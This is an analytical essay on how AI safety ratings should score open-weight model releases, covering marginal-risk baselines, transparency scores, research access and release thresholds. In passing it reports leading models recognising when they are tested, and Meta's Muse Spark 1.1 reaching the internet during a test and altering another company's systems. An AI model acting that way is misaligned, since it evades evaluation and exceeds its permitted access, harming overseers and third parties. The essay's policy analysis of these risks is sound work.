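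| Measured by | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Combined leaderboard | 2–5 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tests | 4–7 months |

Hugging Face and Mozilla both promote open models and might prefer a short lag, but the government institute's range overlaps with theirs. The lag the institute found varied with the test. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer exercises in simulated networks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed.

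An open model's lag behind closed models does not measure its risk. An open translation model and an open hacking model could both be four months behind their closed rivals, but only the hacking model would be a concern. People can also draw opposite conclusions from a short lag. A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because closed models can already do as much, while a critic may answer that defenders had only four months to prepare before the ability became available without monitoring. Who is closer to the truth depends mainly on *s*, the share of attackers whom closed safeguards fail to stop.

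### When the baseline moves

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose a rater allows any release that adds no more than 1 point of risk, and developers publish ten successive models that each add 0.5. Every model passes, but together they add 5 points.

A rater could try to prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date, limiting the cumulative total, or comparing each release only with models that are already open. The table shows the results of applying each remedy to the same ten releases, assuming that developers withhold any model that fails.

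| Rule | Releases that pass | Total risk added |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the day before each release | 10 | 5 |
| Compare with a fixed date | 2 | 1 |
| Limit the total across all developers | 2 | 1 |
| Limit each developer's total, with ten developers | 10 | 5 |
| Compare only with open models | 10 | 5 |

**A fixed date** stops the accumulation, because the third model measures 1.5 against the original baseline. But if someone had already published a 1.5-point model, a copy of it would still fail even though it would add almost nothing. A comparison with the world of January 2026 would also miss later improvements in defense. Defenders repair flaws and learn to detect attacks, so a model that would have been dangerous in January 2026 may do much less harm in 2029.

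**A cumulative limit across all developers** handles copies better, since a copy adds nothing to the total. But the first two developers use up the whole allowance, so the third loses points for what they did. This rewards publishing first, which is a bad incentive in a safety rating. Limiting each developer separately is fairer, but it catches only a company that releases many models in small steps, and ten companies with one model each would all pass.

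**Counting only open models** in the baseline stops a developer from excusing a release by pointing to a closed rival that attackers may be unable to use freely. Suppose the best closed model scores 10 on a test of dangerous ability, the best open one scores 6, and a developer releases an open model that scores 9. The release adds nothing when measured against all models, but it adds 3 points when measured against open ones. That 3 is probably too high, because some attackers do get past the safeguards on closed models. The rule also doesn't prevent developers from raising the risk in small steps, since each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

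Part of the difficulty comes from the pass mark itself. If a rating instead deducted points in proportion to the risk added, with nothing exempt, the ten releases would lose half a point each, or the full 5 points in total. But raters would have to measure risks worth only half a point, and current tests are rarely that precise. A reasonable compromise is to compare each release with the open models available the day before, and separately to add up the risk from each developer's releases since the rating's previous edition. With that total, raters could detect a company that adds risk in small steps within a year, though not an industry that does so over ten years.

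The baseline must also be the risk that existed before the release day. If two developers publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each can say that its model added no risk because the other was available. Both models added the same amount of risk compared with the day before.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes a different reference point, the best closed models, and reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed them. This reference point has the same weakness as a moving baseline. Closed models keep improving, so an open developer that stays four months behind would never face the strictest tests, however dangerous its models became. The framework's other proposal is more useful to a rater: fixed triggers for re-evaluating a model after release, because fine-tuning by others can weaken its protections.

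### What public evidence can support

A rater can easily establish when the weights became public and which open models already existed. Capability comparisons are often available too, though not always from the developer. Z.ai, for example, reported no cybersecurity results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had to measure them itself. According to the framework, leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so even a good score may mislead.

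There is much less evidence about misuse. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* listed about 410,000 early downloads of GLM-5.3, but a download count doesn't show who ran the model or why. Changing *s* moved the result from 5 to 70 in the example above, but its actual value is not public, and closed developers have little reason to publish an estimate of how often their safeguards fail.

Public evidence can therefore support a rough category but not a precise figure. A rater could reasonably say that Large 4 probably added little to the open models of October 2026, and that GLM-5.3 gave attackers the strongest open hacking model so far. But the evidence doesn't justify assigning 0.5 points of added risk to one and 3 to the other. If the developer has published no tests and no outsider has run any, the rater should record the added risk as "unknown", not "low".

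Timing also limits the evidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. Anyone finalizing a rating between those dates would have had no government measurement of what was probably the most capable open model in the world, even though anyone could already download it.

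## What credit openness earns, and whether it belongs in a safety score

Estimates of marginal risk focus on attackers and rarely include the public benefits of a release. Defenders of open weights usually claim that publishing them makes a developer more transparent, lets outsiders do safety research, lets people use a model privately on their own machines, and stops a few companies from controlling AI, the danger Mistral named in its reply to the index. A rater should examine these claims separately, because weights alone deliver some of the benefits much better than others.

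### Disclosure

Disclosure prevents harm when it lets outsiders spot a danger that the developer missed or hid. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), produced by a team from Stanford and its partner universities, is the best evidence on whether open developers disclose more. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. These include 34 on the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the team gathered public information on the other six. Two people scored every indicator independently, and each company could then dispute its results.

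One of the 100 indicators is "Open weights", so a company gets one point for the release itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's public summary, reports that the five companies with open flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones on average, overall and in each of the three domains. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known open developers, all finished in the bottom half.

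| Flagship's weights | Scores out of 100 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 | 32 |
| Withheld | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 | 37 |

The open group's average is 15 points higher, but its median is 5 points lower. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both sell mainly to other businesses, account for the whole gap in averages. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know about training data and risks because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model. Writer and Amazon also sell mainly to businesses, but they kept their flagship models closed. Without these four companies, the open developers average 30 and the closed ones 28. The groups are tiny, so this doesn't prove that the business model explains the difference, but only a two-point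 gap remains that releasing weights might explain.

The gap also depends on how the team classified Mistral, which counted as closed because its flagship at the time, Medium 3, was available only through an API. If Mistral had counted as open, the gap would have been 7 points instead of 15. Meta published its flagship's weights in both 2024 and 2025, and its score fell from 60 to 31. The team had made many indicators stricter, which lowered most companies' scores, but Meta's fell much further than the average.

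Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture, and the open developers averaged 80% on the four indicators about basic model information, against 12.5% for the closed ones. That difference and the point for the release account for just under 4 of the 15 points. Most of the rest comes from disclosures about training data and computing power, which the weights don't reveal. The three big open developers were weakest on the information a safety rater would most want. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 60% on disclosing risks and 80% on disclosing what they had done to reduce them. DeepSeek got 20% on both, Meta 20% and zero, and Alibaba zero on both.

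In its *Openness Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis scores six components of openness separately, each worth up to 3 points: access to the weights, the licence on them, access to the training data, the licence on that data, disclosure of methods, and the training code with its licence. It then converts the total out of 18 to a score out of 100. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence and nothing else gets 6 points, or 33 out of 100. In principle, a developer that released all its data and code but offered the model only through an API could get 14 points, or 78 out of 100.

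The example ratings in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* give OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b full marks for its weights and their licence but none for data. OLMo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, scores 16 of 18, losing points only because its data licence requires attribution. In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the institute's James Landay calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". A safety rater who wants to reward disclosure should therefore score the documents, data and test results that a developer publishes, rather than assume they come with the weights.

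### Outside safety research

The case for releasing weights is much stronger for research. Outsiders can find flaws that a developer missed and invent better ways to test or control models. How much access they need depends on what they want to learn. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers can establish with models of differing openness.

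| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Are published weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Measure or compare how models behave | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour by studying outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour by studying the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

The phrase "only in principle" reflects problems that closed developers could fix. A developer may change a hosted model without notice. On a test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between versions released three months apart in 2023. A hosted product also includes hidden instructions and filters, so a researcher can't tell whether a result came from the model or from these additions. Users usually see only the model's text, not the probabilities it gave to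 other answers. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that developers could let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available and host the model without the additions. They knew of no developer that offered stable versions with the necessary assurances.

Much safety research needs only the top row of the table. Someone who gets a closed model to explain how to make a weapon has shown that the danger exists, whatever filters were running. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, are in a different position. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed the weights for their tampering tests. (Part of this work studies a danger that release itself creates, so a developer should not claim all of it as a benefit.)

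*Modelpedia* (2026) gives some idea of how often researchers depend on such access. It used language models to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Most findings were correlations. Most of the others, including those from experiments in which researchers deliberately changed something inside a model, came from open models. The collection covers all kinds of findings, not just those on safety, and draws only on the papers that an automatic filter ranked as most relevant. Still, the result fits what Michaelov and colleagues would predict. The UK AI Security Institute also has a direct interest in access, since some of its own work on model transparency requires weights, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

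Findings for science as a whole are more mixed. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers and includes image and biology models, found that scientists overwhelmingly used open-weight models. They customised these in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) looked at language models in 21 million articles and found that, among papers using a single model family, the open-weight share reached 44% in 2026. Many scientists evidently manage with closed language models, though using a chatbot to sort documents is very different from studying how it works.

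Researchers also can't answer every question with weights alone. To learn why a model has a dangerous ability, they may need its training data or copies saved during training. Some studies don't need a company's best model, because outsiders can develop and test methods on smaller open models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Landay wants universities to study leading systems directly, because some behaviour may appear only in larger models. A rater who credits research access would have to decide how much credit to give for releasing a smaller model.

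### Whether controlled access could replace weights

A developer could in principle let researchers examine a closed model without giving them a copy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes "white-box" access, in which evaluators can see a model's internal activity and retrain it using their own methods. The same information can help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. The developer can reduce this security risk by providing access through an API, which keeps the weights on its servers, or by having evaluators work on its premises.

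The technology for part of this already exists. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which lets researchers examine the internal states of open-weight models for free on shared computers, without running the models themselves. A closed developer could build something similar, but it would have to guard against theft, which matters much less for a model anyone can download.

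Few outsiders have such access today. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI offer external safety researchers credits for using ordinary models, typically up to $1,000. Anthropic reserves deeper access for "a very limited number" of partners who test models before release, and OpenAI reserves it for trusted outside assessments. Google DeepMind says that researchers it funds may get access to its models and infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that partial access keeps academics and outside evaluators from analysing a system's safety more deeply.

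Even a generous access programme would let the developer choose the researchers. A company could turn down a critic, or end someone's access after an embarrassing result, whereas a doctoral student with Z.ai's weights needs nobody's permission. If an independent body chose the researchers instead, open weights would lose much of their advantage for safety research. Until such a body exists, controlled access can replace open weights for a selected evaluator testing one model, but not for the wider research community.

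Some proposals fall between a private programme and a public download. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues for a legal safe harbour for noncommercial research, provided only verified researchers at nonprofits can get the models and data. This would preserve most of the research benefit and exclude casual misuse. But each researcher would hold a copy that the developer couldn't recall, and one leak would make the restricted release public.

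### Private and local use

People who run a model themselves don't have to send their data to its developer. That prevents harm if the developer would have leaked the data, trained on it or handed it to someone else. AISI points out that these users can also depend on the model, because the provider can't change or withdraw it. A clinic that has checked a model's answers for errors can keep using that exact version.

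Published weights provide this benefit almost by themselves if the user has suitable hardware and staff, which are substantial requirements for a model as large as Mistral Large 4. An organisation that rents computers to run the model has to trust the rental company instead of the developer. Private hosting also protects data only from the developer. If the organisation's own security is poor, its records may be less safe than on a well-run service.

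The privacy that protects a law firm's clients also hides a criminal's requests. A rubric that gives credit for private hosting, as the institute's User Privacy indicator does, should also count the loss of monitoring.

### A check on concentrated power

If only a few companies control the best AI, they decide who gets it, at what price and with which values built in. Landay adds that customers find it harder to switch as their data and history build up on one platform. Governments can exploit this dependence, as the US did when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models. Open weights could reduce these harms by giving people an alternative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning. It lists distributing power and reducing single points of failure among the benefits of open weights, and warns that closed deployment of some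 models might concentrate a great deal of power.

There is less evidence that this works in practice. Atkinson, a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI who supports open-source development in principle, argues that open models have not disrupted the small group of companies that dominate the industry. Landay says that if "open" only means "downloadable", the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag". Dunivin found that Chinese models drove the recent growth in scientists' use of open weights, while use of Meta's Llama and Mistral's models fell from 2025 to 2026. Researchers can therefore change suppliers, as defenders of openness would hope, but they are still choosing among a handful of companies that can afford to train such models.

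Released weights protect people well against losing a model they already have, but much less against falling behind, because the developer alone decides whether to publish the next model. When Meta stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model, Llama's users kept their copies, but those copies gave them no way to make Meta share the new model or to stop competitors from pulling ahead.

### The case for counting these benefits, and the case against

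The main argument for including the benefits is that a safety score should reflect all the harm a decision causes or prevents. Suppose a release adds 10 units of harm through misuse and prevents 4 because outsiders discover flaws that developers then fix. A rater who counts only the misuse will record 10 units of harm when the net is 6. Leaving out research could also give companies a reason to stop releasing the weights of small, harmless models that researchers rely on. And raters already reward closed developers for giving outside researchers money and access, so it would be odd to ignore a company that gives everyone access.

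The counterargument is that a benefit to society is not the same as a safety practice. Closed models also help scientists, teach students and make businesses more productive, but raters don't raise their developers' safety grades for it. Atkinson similarly argues that the law should hold open developers to the same standards as everyone else because openness is not a good in itself. He suggests that supporters like to measure openness partly because it is easy to measure.

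Counting openness could also hide a lack of safety work. If a rubric grades testing, safeguards, incident response, governance and openness from 0 to 4 and weights them equally, a company that publishes everything but does nothing in the other four areas averages 0.8. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, that is a D-, a passing grade. Readers who want to know how open the company is can already check the Openness Index or the transparency index.

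The objection is much weaker against outside safety research than against the other benefits, because finding dangerous flaws in AI models is safety work whoever does it. A safety score should credit disclosures about tests, risks and safeguards, but publishing weights should not earn that credit. Whether to count private use and concentrated power depends on which harms the score covers. The Future of Life Institute lists concentration of power among the harms that its benchmarks don't capture well. If the institute decided to measure this harm, it would have to assess every company's contribution to it, including how easily customers of closed services can take their data elsewhere, rather than just award points for releasing weights.

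A rater who counts benefits has to measure them against the same baseline as risks. A developer can't fairly compare its model's risks with today's world and its benefits with a world that has no open models. If a model adds little risk because equally capable open models already exist, it probably adds little to research or competition either, though researchers may still want several similar models to check whether a finding holds for all of them.

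### Counting openness twice

Suppose a designer gives 10% of a rubric to publishing weights, because outsiders can then study the model, and another 10% to supporting outside safety research. Published weights also earn full marks in the second category because they give researchers deep access. A developer that uploads its model and never speaks to a researcher gets 20% of the total, while a closed developer that pays 50 independent researchers and lets them examine its model's internal workings gets 10%. The rubric counts the benefit of outside research twice for the first developer and once for the second.

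One action can still deserve credit under two indicators if it has two separate benefits. Publishing weights, for example, can protect a patient's records and also help someone study deception in language models. To find double counting, a designer can write beside each indicator which harm it is supposed to reduce and how. If an action earns credit under two indicators for reducing the same harm in the same way, one of the indicators has to change.

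The Future of Life Institute avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it has no indicator that rewards release as such, but it does credit open weights in more than one place. Its indicator on supporting external safety research covers mentorship, funding and deep access to models. The institute found no mentorship programme or research funding at Mistral, Z.ai or Alibaba, but recorded that their open-weight releases provide "de facto deep access". It also noted that DeepSeek publishes copies of its models saved during training, which give researchers more than weights alone would.

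This credit could offset much of what the same companies lose on the fine-tuning indicator. The research indicator is one of four in Existential Safety. If reviewers weighted those four equally, weighted the research indicator's three parts equally and gave full marks for access, publishing weights would add 0.056 to a company's overall score. The largest loss on fine-tuning under equal weightings was 0.074. If private hosting made up half of the User Privacy indicator, it would add another 0.037, and the two credits together would slightly exceed that loss. Reviewers may have used quite different weightings. All four companies got an F in Existential Safety, but a company could receive a credit of this size and still get an F.

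The institute also applied the credit unevenly. It recorded Alibaba's open Qwen models as deep access for researchers, but in its fine-tuning entry it treated Alibaba's frontier weights as protected because the flagship model was closed. Alibaba could therefore benefit from openness in one domain and secrecy in another. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published weights, but their entries under external research don't mention those models.

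A designer could remove the double counting in the invented rubric by deleting "publishes weights". The research indicator would then test whether outsiders the developer did not choose can examine and alter the model. Open weights would pass, and so would a closed developer's programme if an independent body selected the participants. Or the designer could keep the credit for release and limit the research indicator to further help, such as funding, computing time, training data and prompt responses to reported flaws. Mistral would then get little credit for research unless it did more than publish its models.

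Counting the papers that outsiders write about a model would credit the same benefit twice, because the rubric already rewards access for making those papers possible. It would also favor popular models. *Modelpedia* found that researchers concentrated on the Llama, GPT and Mistral families, so a large company could earn points for being well known while a small developer with equally open models got none.

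Deductions should also be checked for double counting. A rater might take points from an open developer because users can remove its model's safeguards, and again because the developer can't ban people who misuse downloaded copies. If both deductions account for the same expected misuse, the rater has counted that harm twice.

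## Choosing a rule for the rubric

Three invented companies, all of which publish their weights, show how the candidate rules differ. Company A has a weak model and didn't test it for dangerous abilities. Company B has a capable model and tested it before release. Company C's model is as capable as B's, but C published it without testing. Before any deduction for release, they score 40, 60 and 40 out of 100. The table shows their scores under each rule if the rater can deduct 15 points.

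| Rule | A: weak, untested | B: capable, tested | C: capable, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Capability threshold | 40 | 45 | 25 |
| Conduct test | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| Threshold and conduct test combined | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| No deduction | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Under the combined rule, a company loses points only if both conditions apply: its model is above the threshold and the company failed the conduct test. If a rater deducted points when either condition applied, all three companies would lose 15 points, as they would under the flat penalty.

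B ranks first in every row. The rules differ in whether B loses points for a carefully prepared release, and in whether a reader can tell C's capable, untested model from A's weak one.

### A flat penalty

Some dangers of publishing weights would not show up in a test of the model's own abilities. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how attackers may look for weaknesses in a closed model by studying a similar open one, which the closed model's developer can't monitor. A flat penalty allows for side effects like this and for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It also doesn't depend on test results, which a developer could withhold.

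In the example, though, the flat penalty doesn't change the order of the open companies. It matters only when a reader compares them with closed ones. Suppose company D has a closed model and scores 50. B beats D by 10 points without the penalty and trails by 5 with it. That is defensible if the score measures risk and B's model is dangerous, but B would lose the same 15 points for a harmless translation model. Open models also vary widely in size. CFG found in July 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others.

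This rule also creates poor incentives. A and C would each gain 15 points by withholding their weights, so the rater discourages a harmless release as strongly as a dangerous one. A company that has already lost the points for releasing a small model loses nothing more by releasing a powerful one. The rater could instead deduct points for every release, but then a developer that released twenty small models would score far lower than C.

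Brookings' commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026) warns that US rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. A rating has less force than a law, and national leadership is not a measure of safety. But the objection still applies on a smaller scale if banks and hospitals use the rating to choose suppliers.

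### A capability threshold

With a capability threshold, A keeps its 40 points and C drops to 25, so the deduction falls on a model that could do serious harm. This fits the break-even example, where losing the ability to withdraw a model mattered more as the possible harm grew.

But B loses the same 15 points as C, so this rule gives B no credit for testing. A developer can avoid the deduction by publishing only weaker models, as the designer intends, but it might also avoid running tests that could put its model above the threshold. The rater therefore has to decide in advance how to treat a missing result. Counting untested models as below the threshold would let C keep all 40 points without testing, while counting them as above it would take 15 points from A, whose model is plainly weak. A workable default is to presume that a model is above the threshold if its general ability is close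 to that of models already there, and to let the developer use tests to show otherwise.

A single threshold also makes small differences count for too much. If the threshold is 50 and the test has a margin of error of 3 points, models that score 49 and 51 may be equally dangerous, yet only the second model's developer loses 15 points. The rater could instead phase in the deduction, taking half a point for each point a model scores above 50, up to a maximum of 15. A developer would then lose half a point for a model that scores 51 and the full 15 for one that scores 80 or more.

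### Thresholds in policy

Governments have considered thresholds too, with more at stake because they can restrict a release, while a rater can only lower the developer's score. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US commerce department, advised the government to monitor open weights without restricting them for the time being. NTIA's *Recommendations* outline a threshold system in which officials would choose early warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and list possible responses. They would consider restrictions only once the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

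NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and too little to rule them out later, so a rater can't fairly cite it as finding open release safe. Its advice also predates GLM-5.3 by two years, and President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025. NTIA's demand for strong evidence makes sense for a government that might forbid a release, but a rater could reasonably deduct a few points on less evidence.

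The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives open developers lighter duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". Under Article 53, a provider of a general-purpose model can skip some technical documentation if it publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The law presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

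The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026) note in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them. Above the threshold, an open developer therefore loses an exemption but is not penalised for being open. CFG reports that, because published models are hard to monitor, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages open developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. A rater could likewise exempt small open developers from some documentation indicators and end the exemption above a threshold.

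The number of calculations used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger by itself. NTIA recommended using such numbers as a first step to find models that deserve a closer look, because the numbers become outdated as methods improve. Its example was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Some tools for designing biological molecules have only a few hundred million parameters. A rater could use size or computing power to decide which models to test, then base the deduction on the results.

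CFG proposes several tiers of access instead of a single cutoff. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as they apply for genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox without getting the weights. CFG accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. A rater following this design could deduct less for releasing weights to verified researchers than for releasing them publicly. The design remains a proposal, although Özcan and colleagues have since restated the need for clear thresholds for open release.

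### Open weights and the US voluntary review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government review of advanced models before release. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) connects the order to reports about new models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. Officials showed companies the review framework on August 4. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that this seemed to leave out the models that worried Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

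The exclusion soon looked temporary. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported on August 5 that officials had told companies they might add open models. Eight days later 凤凰网, relaying a report by WIRED, wrote that a White House official expected to include open models within months, once those models matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described this as reversing, or at least softening, the earlier position. The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not read the rule.

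According to 凤凰网, some officials worried that if only closed models can get official approval, businesses may avoid open models that have no equivalent certificate, even when they are cheaper. Raters should share this worry, because leaving open models out of a ranking could harm their developers in the same way, even if the rater deducts no points.

The technology-policy scholar Mark MacCarthy objected to the exclusion for a different reason in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). MacCarthy argued that companies should reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they make the separate business decision to publish its weights. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's mistake had let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse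 Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no sense in exempting the new version from the testing that the old one needed.

MacCarthy then answered the common objection that safeguards on open models are pointless because people can remove them. He replied that people can also get around closed models' safeguards, by fine-tuning or distilling the model. The comparison is weak, because distillation only produces another model, while someone with the weights can alter the original directly. But he is right that developers should still add safeguards, since many users will leave them on.

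The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a dangerous open model. MacCarthy replied that many people depend on download platforms and cloud companies that US law can reach, while controlling offshore services would take international cooperation. A rater doesn't have this problem because it can grade a developer in Paris or Beijing by the same rule as one in California.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exclusion. It argues that reviewers can examine a closed model as a definite product under controlled conditions, whereas an open one begins "a different life" after publication. That is a good reason to doubt tests that cover only the released version, but it does little to justify skipping testing, because the developer can still change or withhold the model before publication.

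### Who measures, and against what

A rater who adopts a threshold has to say whose measurements count. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the US government had agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Open developers outside these agreements, such as Z.ai, can still get an independent result, because a government centre or a university can download a published model and test it without permission. A threshold is therefore easier to apply to them than to a closed developer that refuses to cooperate, though the results may arrive weeks after the release.

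CFG wants government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and document the test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. It compares two reports on biological misuse to show why specialists matter. The US National Academies of Sciences studied specialised biological design tools, while RAND, a research organisation, mainly studied general language models. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still took substantial expertise, but RAND described the danger as much more urgent. A rater who set one threshold for "biology" would have to decide which of these technologies it covered.

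The tests also have to cover versions of the model that an attacker might make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers still have no rigorous way to estimate the worst case. The rater should therefore specify how much retraining the testers must attempt and which tools they must give the model. Otherwise a developer could pass by making only a weak attempt to misuse its own model.

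A threshold can be absolute (a fixed level of ability) or relative to the best models of the day. The reported White House threshold is absolute if officials keep it at the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6, but relative if "frontier" means the best models at the time of the review.

The choice of rule has large effects because open models follow closed ones closely. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its index of general capability, which implies progress of about 2 points a month. Suppose the best closed model now scores 160, the best open one scores 152, and both keep improving at that rate.

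| Threshold | Open model now (152) | In 4 months (160) | In 12 months (176) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 160 | Below | Reaches it | Above |
| Within 5 points of the best closed model | Below | Below | Below |
| Within 10 points of the best closed model | Above | Above | Above |

With a relative threshold, the best open model is always exempt or always above the threshold, depending on a five-point choice unrelated to danger. A fixed threshold applies to the model as soon as it reaches the chosen ability. But a fixed threshold can become too strict as defences improve, and eventually even small models may exceed it. A designer could define the threshold by a dangerous task, such as building a working exploit without human help, and review it before each edition.

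Developers can test against both kinds of threshold. According to *OpenAI's GPT-OSS is already old news*, the company asked two questions before releasing gpt-oss: whether a retrained version would reach OpenAI's own "High" level, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

### A conduct test

Under a conduct test, B keeps its 60 points and has no reason to close its model. C can raise its score by testing, and can keep its weights public if the results are reassuring. A conduct test suits a score that measures care, because the developer controls everything the rater grades.

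Few open releases would pass a demanding version of the rule today. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review RAND published in May, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly suit closed models, fail to account for risks specific to open weights. They proposed four criteria for evaluating open models in proportion to those risks, then compared the criteria with developers' practices for 37 open-weight model families released from January 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

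If passing required all four criteria, the developers of 36 families would lose the full 15 points. If each criterion earned a quarter of the credit, at least 19 families would still earn none. Such a test would lower most open developers' scores, but it would not penalise openness, because each could recover the points by evaluating its next model properly and still publish the weights. At first, it would also do little to distinguish between open developers.

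The review covered only open models, so it doesn't show that open developers are less careful than closed ones. If a rater applied the test only to open releases, C could recover its 15 points by moving the same untested model behind an API. Closed developers should face an equivalent test that replaces some of the retraining with attempts to get past the service's filters.

The weakness of a pure conduct test is that A, which failed to test a weak model, loses as much as C. A small developer could spend a large part of its budget on tests that were unlikely to find anything. The rater can reduce this waste by requiring only a quick check of weak models and more thorough tests of strong ones, which brings a capability threshold back into the rule.

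A company could also run every test, find that its model is dangerous, and release it anyway. This company would pass if the rater only checked that the tests took place. B deserves to keep its 60 points only if its results were reassuring or it fixed the problems before release.

### Evidence instead of promises

Readers of AI Lab Watch worried about giving companies points for promises, and a conduct test has the same problem if the rater accepts a plan as evidence. CFG's example of Meta is a good reason not to. Meta had a safety framework when it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, but it published no assessment of the models against that framework, and the framework didn't commit it to publishing one. A strict rater would give Meta no credit under the conduct test for the framework alone.

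The rater would look for things that happened before the release:

- a dated test report on the same weights that the company published, not an earlier preview
- results for versions that testers had retrained to cause harm
- the names of outside testers, with the time and access they had
- a written decision that explains why the results justified release
- a delay, a repair or a withheld model after a bad result

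OpenAI postponed its open model in July 2025, citing safety concerns. The rater shouldn't require such a delay, because a company with consistently good test results may never have had to delay anything. But if a company has published every model on schedule regardless of what its tests found, its claim that a bad result would stop a release is hard to believe.

Some evidence, such as the details of a biology test, may be too dangerous to publish. An auditor could confirm when a company tested a model and whether it followed its own rules, without revealing the test questions. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six developers have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. All of them except Anthropic have published the weights of at least one model. (SpaceX owns xAI, which released Grok 1.) However, the companies will hire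 their own auditors. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not among the six, so a rater would need to accept comparable evidence from developers outside the agreement.

### No deduction

A designer might decide that the rest of the rubric already covers everything that matters. Before any rule about release applies, B leads C by 20 points because B tested its model. If the whole gap comes from testing, C loses 35 points under a conduct test for failing to test, 20 through the ordinary indicators and 15 through the new rule. A designer who wants to keep the conduct test can avoid this double penalty by limiting the test to evidence that the other indicators don't cover, such as results for retrained versions.

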